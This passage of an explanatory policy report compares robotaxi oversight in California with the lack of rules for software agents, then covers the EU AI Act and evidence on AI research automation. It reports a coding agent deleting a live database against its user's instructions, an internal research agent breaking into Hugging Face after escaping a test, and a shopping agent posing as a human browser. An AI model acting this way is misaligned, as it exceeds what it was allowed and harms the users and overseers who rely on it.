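The amended order requires less than earlier versions did. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises it for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that fail to report. NHTSA considered changes again in 2026 but kept the order as it was. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) argues that minor collisions seldom lead to useful investigations, and that reports of near misses would add to companies' work. The agency plans to turn the three-year order into a permanent regulation. California requires companies to keep sending the same crash reports to the DMV even if NHTSA rescinds the order.

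The federal definition of a crash leaves out near misses, even when they reveal a hazard. It did not cover the construction-zone incidents that led to Waymo's freeway ban, because they involved no collisions. The DMV could still act because it can restrict a permit over a hazard even if no collision has happened.

The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends, revokes or restricts a permit, but it can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. It can limit a fleet's size, hours or roads. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo could keep operating on surface streets during its freeway ban. A company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force while it waits.

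NHTSA's main tool is the recall, in which a company declares a safety defect and fixes it, often with a software update. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over construction zones and closed ramps, according to CBS News. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one of them for cars that enter closed freeway lanes. The company was still working on a remedy for that defect, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). California's rules make an open recall of driving software a separate ground for immediate suspension, so a company that reports such a defect to NHTSA also gives California a reason to act.

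Regulators also check whether fixes work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had passed stopped school buses, and said a software update had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations came after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out why. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

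### The Cruise case

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), is the clearest example of the power to suspend. In August 2023, California regulators voted to expand robotaxi services, which let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

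On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

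Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown officials everything.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that poor internet connections had interfered. Staff had relied on the video and had not told officials about the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It did not find that leaders had intended to deceive regulators.

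On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The DMV said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

Cruise faced further penalties under the crash-reporting order because its first reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. California's Public Utilities Commission collected another $112,500.

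These sums were trivial compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension probably contributed to the closure, because Cruise lost more than a year of driverless service while Waymo moved ahead, but the losses might have led GM to close the business anyway.

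Public dislike of robotaxis explains little of the DMV's decision to punish Cruise. San Francisco residents had complained about Waymo's cars as well, yet Waymo kept its permits and expanded in the same city. The DMV punished Cruise for a dangerous manoeuvre and a misleading account of it. It could do this because Cruise needed a permit, had a duty to report and operated a car that recorded the crash.

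### What agent developers must do

No American agency approves general-purpose software agents before launch. Some uses need approval under sector-specific laws. Software that diagnoses disease, for example, can need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model, and the largest ones must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. But developers don't need anyone's permission to release the model, and a smaller company that builds an agent on another firm's model doesn't have to publish a report.

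Developers therefore decide which safety tests to run and publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, web browsers and tools for automating office work. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Thirteen of the agents could work with very little human involvement, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent's own behaviour for only four of those.

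A developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so the counts measure disclosure rather than safety. Some developers also publish tests of the underlying model, but these only partly show how an agent will behave. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent email in a chat window may behave differently once it can open a customer's inbox and follow instructions hidden in a message.

A robotaxi's operator must tell NHTSA if the car causes even a modest amount of damage, but a software agent's developer has no general duty to report accidents. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, a software company, deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The public learned of the deletion because Lemkin posted about it online. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced new safeguards.

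SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A deleted customer database does not qualify, because the definition covers only loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts of model weights, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

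Other reporting laws depend on the kind of harm. Every state requires companies to notify people when someone obtains certain personal data without permission, and publicly traded companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. These laws cover an agent that leaks medical records but often don't cover one that destroys them, because nobody has obtained the data.

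The developer or the customer can usually switch an agent off, but an outsider who wants it stopped generally has to go to court. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, alleging that the agent disguised itself as a human's web browser. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can also obtain orders against a company, but it tends to act slowly. Its five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance came in December 2023, more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using it. By comparison, the DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash.

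The federal government can move faster when it sees a threat to national security, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. But that was an exceptional measure against a frontier company, and it doesn't routinely protect people from a software agent that mishandles payroll.

| Stage | Driverless taxi in California | General-purpose software agent in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Permits for testing, deployment and passenger service; at least 50,000 miles in each test phase; a safety case | No general permit; frontier developers publish a report on new models; some sectors require approval |
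| Evidence of safety tests | Company must submit it to the DMV | Mostly voluntary; developers of 5 of 30 leading agents publish results of their own tests |
| In operation | Quarterly reports; 30-second response to emergency services; police notices | No general monitoring by the state |
| After an accident | Report to NHTSA within five days if serious, with the same report to the DMV | Report to California within 15 days for a few severe frontier incidents; separate notices for data breaches |
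| Who can halt it | The company; the DMV, immediately if necessary; the Public Utilities Commission | The developer or customer; a court; the FTC after an investigation; federal officials in some national security cases |

### How much fear explains

California's permit system began with a 2012 law, passed when hardly anyone had seen a driverless car. Google, whose driverless car project later became Waymo, supported the law because it wanted clear permission to use the roads, and the governor signed it at the company's headquarters. Texas let driverless cars operate from 2017 without a special state permit and tightened that policy only recently. Differences in how Texans and Californians felt about the technology probably do not explain the contrast.

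Federal policy fits the explanation even less well. Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, yet NHTSA spent the summer of 2026 making the cars easier to launch. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for reviewing them and moved towards dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars with no driver. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a letter of 8 July in which the agency also warned developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. An agency trying to appease frightened voters would be unlikely to loosen the rules while issuing such a warning.

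Existing vehicle law explains much more. Congress gave the federal government power over car safety in 1966, and NHTSA bases its crash-reporting order on that statute by treating driving software as "motor vehicle equipment", so it didn't need a new law about AI. Congress acted partly because of public anger at carmakers, which Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had stirred up in 1965. Distrust of ordinary cars sixty years ago may therefore have shaped the rules for robotaxis.

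Driverless cars are also regulated because they can kill strangers who never agreed to use them, which is the same reason governments license human drivers. A car has a number plate and a company that operates it, so responsibility is easier to trace than when a software agent makes a mistake. The cause of an agent's mistake may lie with the developer of the model, the company that built the agent, the business that gave it access to its systems, or the employee who wrote the instruction. Staufer and colleagues also found that most of the agents they studied had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI to the people and websites they deal with.

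Lawmakers would also struggle to define an agent. Engineers sort automated driving into five levels, and NHTSA's order uses that scale to specify which vehicles it covers. There is no accepted equivalent for software agents. A broad definition could include an email filter, while a narrow one might miss a chatbot that gains access to a bank account after an update.

NHTSA's order suggests ways around these last two obstacles. It applies only to companies that the agency lists and serves with the order, so NHTSA can choose whom to cover without waiting for a definition that settles every case. When several companies share responsibility for one car, usually only one of them has to report a crash. A regulator with the necessary legal authority could do the same with the makers of the 30 agents in the index. One reason this hasn't happened may be that few voters are asking for it.

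Fear does little to explain why driverless cars need permits, but it probably does more to explain why the rules have become stricter in places. California, for example, let police issue the new notices after years of complaints that nobody could ticket a car without a driver. Only that extra strictness counts as friction caused by fear, because the basic permits, insurance and crash reports would have slowed robotaxis anyway.

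### Where general law runs out

Critics of special rules for agents argue that the law already covers them. In April 2023 the FTC and three other federal agencies said that their existing powers apply to automated systems. A bank that uses an agent to refuse loans must still obey the laws against discrimination and give applicants its reasons. A company that promises customers secure software can face an FTC case if its agent leaks their data. These critics see no more reason to require permits for agents than for spreadsheets, because they think what matters is how software is used and what harm it does.

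Courts have shown little sympathy for companies that blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has since passed a law, AB 316, that prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

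General law works well when a known company causes a definite loss to someone who can prove it. The Air Canada passenger had a screenshot of the conversation, but an applicant wrongly rejected by a software agent may have no comparable evidence.

Financial losses are harder to recover than the costs of an injury. American negligence law often bars claims for purely economic loss, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. A business that buys a software agent can rely on its contract instead, but software contracts commonly cap what the seller has to pay. Other businesses harmed by the agent's error may have no contract with the seller.

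Criminal law has a different gap. The main federal law against hacking generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. If an agent breaks into a computer on its own while pursuing a harmless task, prosecutors may find that no one intended it. The victim could still sue for negligence, but would have to show what precautions a careful developer should have taken, and there is no settled standard for agents.

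Liability also applies only after the harm is done. The threat of a lawsuit encourages care only up to what a company can pay, and a catastrophe that killed thousands could cost far more than any developer or its insurers could cover. California's car rules don't depend on that threat alone, because the DMV can keep a dangerous vehicle off the road before it hurts anyone.

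## How everyday harms shaped the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (2024) regulates hiring software, chatbots and the models behind them in a single law. It covers many of the decisions that people tell pollsters AI should not make alone, such as who gets a job or a loan. Its drafters had reasons other than public distrust for choosing those uses, although the overlap makes the law look like a response to it. The rules for hiring software were postponed in 2026, so they take effect well after the rules for frontier models, which already apply.

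### How the Act sorts AI

The Act's strictest rules are bans. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU has been allowed to use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and penalising them for it in unrelated parts of life. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists other banned practices, including manipulative techniques, indiscriminate collection of facial images, and software that reads the emotions of employees or pupils. Some bans have exceptions, so police may still use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

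*High-risk* systems are legal, but their developers must assess the risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee and override the system. An employer or public agency that uses one must assign somebody to supervise it and must tell people when it helps make decisions about them. This disclosure would make job applicants aware of screening software they might otherwise not notice.

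Under the Act's transparency rules, for example, providers of chatbots must inform users that they are dealing with AI, and providers of image generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Separate rules require all developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also deal with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from such models.

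| Type of AI | When the rules apply | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025; December 2026 for AI that makes intimate images without consent | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Chatbots and AI-generated content | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
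| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

A large company that uses AI to read its employees' emotions can face more than twice the fine of one that neglects the risks of a frontier model.

### Hiring, medicine and cars

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, including facial recognition at a distance and emotion recognition where it is still legal;
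- critical infrastructure, where AI helps keep road traffic or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity safe;
- education, including admissions, grading and the detection of cheating;
- employment, from filtering applications to promotion, dismissal and monitoring;
- essential services, including welfare eligibility, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls;
- policing, including lie detectors and assessments of evidence;
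- migration, including asylum applications and risk assessments of travellers;
- courts and elections.

A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents by type. But it is always high-risk if it profiles people, for example by predicting how reliable a job applicant will be.

Medical diagnosis is not listed in Annex III, but medical software can become high-risk through Annex I, a list of older EU product laws. The AI must be a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that reads scans for signs of cancer usually meets both conditions, but a chatbot that advises patients about cancer usually doesn't, provided its maker does not intend it as a medical device.

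Annex I also lists the EU's laws on cars, aircraft, ships and trains, but in a separate part, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply to driverless cars only indirectly. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Until then, a robotaxi company mostly has to satisfy vehicle law, under which authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale.

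### From intended uses to general-purpose models

The Commission set out its first plan in a White Paper in February 2020. It proposed strict rules for AI used in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way likely to cause significant harm. AI used for recruitment or remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector. In the public consultation that followed, 90 per cent of respondents rated possible breaches of fundamental rights as an important or very important concern. 87 per cent said the same of discrimination and 82 per cent of threats to safety. But the 1,215 people and organisations that responded had chosen to do so, and only about a third were individual citizens, so the results are a poor measure of public opinion.

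The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems mainly by their *intended purpose*, the use that the developer specifies in its instructions and sales material. This worked well for a product that ranks job applicants but badly for a large language model, which can rank applicants, write advertisements or explain a blood test, depending on what the user asks. The model's developer could say that it intended no high-risk purpose. A company that built a hiring product on the model would then be responsible for a system whose most important component it had neither trained nor examined.

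National governments began discussing rules for general-purpose AI in late 2021, before most people had heard of it. The Council, where those governments negotiate EU law, included some rules in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, too late to have prompted these rules. ChatGPT had much more influence on the European Parliament, whose June 2023 position added separate duties for the developers of what it called foundation models.

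In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers. Negotiators compromised on light duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most powerful. They reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act was signed on 13 June 2024 (European Sources Online). The EU thus regulated frontier AI through a bill about hiring, policing and credit, partly because the bill was already before Parliament when ChatGPT appeared.

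### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of the model's internal settings times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion settings and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

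6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the category if it is unusually capable.

Developers in this category must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. These are largely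 the dangers that worry researchers who study catastrophic risk.

Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but the amount needed to build a dangerous model can fall. If AI software became three times as efficient each year, for example, after two years a company could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computing power. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to keep doing so. Unlike intended purpose, though, the threshold doesn't depend on who will use a model or whether the public will recognise it as AI.

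### Whether public distrust chose the list

Public distrust only partly explains which uses the Act restricts. Hiring and welfare decisions are among the most distrusted uses, and the Act restricts both. But three-quarters of the British public were concerned about driverless cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle law. Only 39 per cent were concerned about police facial recognition, yet the Act bans some forms and classes others as high-risk. In medicine, people are most comfortable with AI reading a scan for a doctor, which is the medical use that the Act regulates most heavily. The Act also excludes military AI, although many Americans strongly object to letting AI choose targets.

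British and American polls from 2024 and later are a rough guide to what EU citizens thought in 2021. German attitudes match the list better. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, the German public rated AI that decides on hiring and dismissal about 22 points riskier than driverless cars. That survey also came too late to influence the drafters, but it leaves open the possibility that EU public opinion was closer to the Act than British opinion was.

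Product-safety law explains the Act's treatment of cars without reference to public feeling. For goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, EU law sets general requirements and leaves the detail to technical standards. The Act copies this approach, so its drafters could apply the Act directly to those goods. Cars and aircraft already had their own detailed approval systems, and a second set of checks would have overlapped with them. The exclusion of military AI also has a legal explanation, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

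Europe's long history of rules against automated judgments about people explains why credit scoring is in Annex III better than product-safety law does, because a refused loan injures nobody physically. In 1978, France prohibited courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive protected people from important decisions based only on automated assessments of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The EU's 2016 data protection law uses online credit applications and recruitment as its examples of such decisions. Credit scoring and recruitment, two of the best-known entries in Annex III, therefore have precedents much older than ChatGPT or modern polling about AI.

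Scandals probably influenced the Act's details. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, driving many into debt. Its software scored claims for risk and treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and three months later the Commission proposed classifying AI that assesses eligibility for welfare as high-risk. The affair did not introduce the idea, since the White Paper had already suggested social security as a possible high-risk area in February 2020, but it may have confirmed the choice, and it gave supporters a persuasive example.

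The ban on indiscriminate collection of facial images is easier to connect with a scandal. In January 2020, journalists revealed that Clearview AI had copied billions of photographs from websites to build a facial recognition tool for police. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban, but Parliament added it during the negotiations.

Older law supplied most of the categories on the list, and scandals made some of them more urgent, so public distrust alone did not determine what the list included. Distrust may have mattered earlier, because fear of computerised records in the 1970s helped produce the data protection laws on which the drafters built. It probably also made politicians more willing to pass a law at all. To show that it did more, historians would need evidence that lawmakers added or removed particular uses in response to public opinion.

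### Frontier rules take effect first

Under the original timetable, most high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026, the same day the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices and other products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission's powers over model developers began on schedule.

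As the Parliament and Council said, the standards that companies need were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had reported setting up a single point of contact for enforcement, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). General-purpose models did not depend on those national bodies, because the Commission's AI Office supervises their developers directly. The change of order therefore had more to do with administration than with a decision that frontier models were more dangerous than hiring software.

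The delay may leave some products exempt long after it ends. According to Legal 500, the rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market at the new date only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using screening software released in 2027 for years without the rules applying to it, although systems for public authorities do not get this open-ended exemption. The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

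Lawmakers moved faster on a harm the public could easily see. The same amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and that on the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. The amendment refers to an "urgent need" created by the spread of these apps. Public anger probably did help to add this use to the list of banned ones, and the ban was in force within about five months of the amendment's adoption.

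### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI never intended to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models of that kind. The Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

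Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the exemptions are narrower than they look. The Act covers an AI *system* once a company puts it into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. A model becomes part of a system when engineers connect it to tools, data and other software, as they must for it to do useful research. On this reading, a model can legally be on the market even if it has no customers. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its legal rules, a developer's model counts as on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

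The research exemption also requires science to be the "sole" purpose. A coding agent that both helps train the next model and maintains the company's commercial products would probably fall outside it. Pistillo adds that exempting internal general-purpose models would be odd for a law meant to focus on risk, because the Act would still cover a company's weaker internal tools.

The argument has two weak points. First, it relies heavily on a recital, and the EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret rules but does not treat them as rules. Second, the company's own use must have a connection with the EU. An employee in Dublin might provide that connection by using an internal coding agent, or research the agent produced in California, but a company could avoid this by keeping both the agent and its research out of its European offices.

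The same recital supports both sides. It exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It then says, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Freshfields, another law firm, notes that Commission guidance counts a model as on the market if it supports internal processes that are essential to a product or service. A model that writes much of the code for the company's next product might count as on the market, but no court has ruled on this.

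The uncertainty matters less if the company later releases a powerful model. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies throughout such a model's development, so the developer can't use it internally for months and address its dangers only just before release. If Scannell's interpretation is right, the duty might not apply to a model that the company uses only for research and then deletes.

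A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act while a company tests a model, but can do so if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Scannell considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as trials of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in. Even if courts accept the Commission's view, it would allow officials to act only after an escape and would not require a laboratory to secure its test environment beforehand.

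### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct problems or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office began by requesting documents, sending its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The Office has also opened a complaints channel for the public and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel is more likely to produce information about internal models.

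The summer's incidents soon became the main subject. On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in Dublin that the Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models. On 6 November the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

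Officials and politicians have given different accounts of how much the companies reported on their own initiative. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the first incidents before the public knew, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. In November, Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that a duty to report will not be enough, because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

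On 9 November, Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible next step, though some news reports called the October requests an investigation. By early December, the Commission had announced no fine and no finding that a model developer had broken the Act. An open letter described by Uuk urges the Commission to use its stronger powers and to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results. This would take staff, and according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, just over 40 of the Office's more than 140 employees work on AI safety.

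## What outsiders can see of enterprise and research automation

Anyone without the AI Office's power to demand documents has to rely on surveys, usage statistics and whatever AI companies choose to publish. Government statisticians regularly survey businesses about AI, so outsiders know roughly how many businesses use it but very little about what agents do inside them. No such survey covers the automation of AI research, and nearly every figure on it comes from the laboratory concerned.

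### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent were using it from December 2025 to May 2026.

That figure depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", as opposed to simple tasks like drafting emails. It now asks about use "in any business function". The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 around 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that about that share were using it at the end of June. The rate then appears to have nearly doubled by December, but nobody can tell how much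 of the rise came from the new wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) measures growth only up to September 2025, before the change, and finds a rise of 68 per cent in a year.

Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. According to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed, over 20 per cent of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, businesses had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent.

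Workers report much more use than firms do. In a November 2025 population survey, about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work, while Allen puts the share of firms at about 18 per cent. Part of the gap exists because large firms use AI more and employ more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that the business figure rises from 18 to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Some of the rest may come from employees who use a chatbot without telling their managers. Surveys of executives can also miss this use, because a chief executive may know which tools the company has bought but not which ones the staff use.

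These adoption rates reveal little about the use of agents. A bakery whose owner drafts a notice with a chatbot and a bank whose agents pay thousands of invoices overnight each count as one business using AI. Weighting by employment makes the bank count for more, but its weight would be the same if its agents only summarised meetings.

AI developers can see more, because their customers' requests pass through their computers. Anthropic (2026) based one usage report on anonymised transcripts from November 2025, some from its chat application and some from its API, which businesses use to build Anthropic's model, Claude, into their own software. The company had Claude answer questions about each transcript, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, an earlier edition found that nearly eight in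 ten business interactions were automated and about 44 per cent of API traffic involved coding.

These reports come closer to measuring what agents do, but they cover only one developer's customers and leave out businesses that reach Claude through another company's cloud service. A transcript may show that Claude approved a refund without showing whether the money went to the right person or whether an employee reviewed the decision first. Businesses have this information, but no survey or usage report collects it.

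### Finding out that an agent handled a case

An insurer might use an AI agent to read claims, gather documents and recommend which claims to refuse, with an employee approving the recommendations. A claimant who is refused receives a letter with the employee's name on it. She might guess that software was involved if the refusal arrived within a minute, but no general American law requires the insurer to tell her. The agent is also unlikely to tell her, since most of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI.

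European data protection law gives the claimant more protection. A company must tell people when it makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects solely by automated means, and they can usually demand that a human review it. The insurer can argue that this doesn't apply because an employee approved the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The claimant would still need to know about the agent before she could argue that the employee merely approved whatever it recommended.

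American states are beginning to borrow from the European approach, as Gabe Maldoff, a privacy lawyer, explains in Goodwin's *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026). California did so on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that a federation of unions sponsored the bill, while the state's chamber of commerce objected that its definitions were too broad.

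Decisions such as hiring and dismissal already worry the public, but most of an enterprise agent's work is more routine, such as changing a delivery date, closing a complaint or correcting an address. Rules about serious decisions rarely cover this work. Customers learn about the agent only if the company mentions it or something goes visibly wrong. Some employees know more because they work beside the agent and see its output every day.

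### What laboratories publish about automated research

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on AI research automation. *When AI builds itself*, released in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared software) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure does not show who decided what code to write.

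The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is a poor guide to how much faster the company works, because people still have to review the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. An engineer might ask for a piece of code, read it and then ask for the next. At AL4, AI "leads", doing most of the work under supervision. An engineer might ask Claude to find out why a training run is slow and fix it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and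 development had reached AL4 by August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated that contribution.

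Using a model was practical because a human panel would have struggled with that many records. But both models came from the company whose progress they were used to measure, and they could share the same mistakes. If Claude tends to describe a task as finished when an engineer had to fix it, the second Claude might also count it as finished. The results could also understate automation, since staff may use Claude for work they never write down.

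The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent may overstate how much the work changed. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them all to AL4 within a few months. A decision to supervise Claude less closely could have had the same effect, but that would reflect a change in the company's caution more than in the model's ability.

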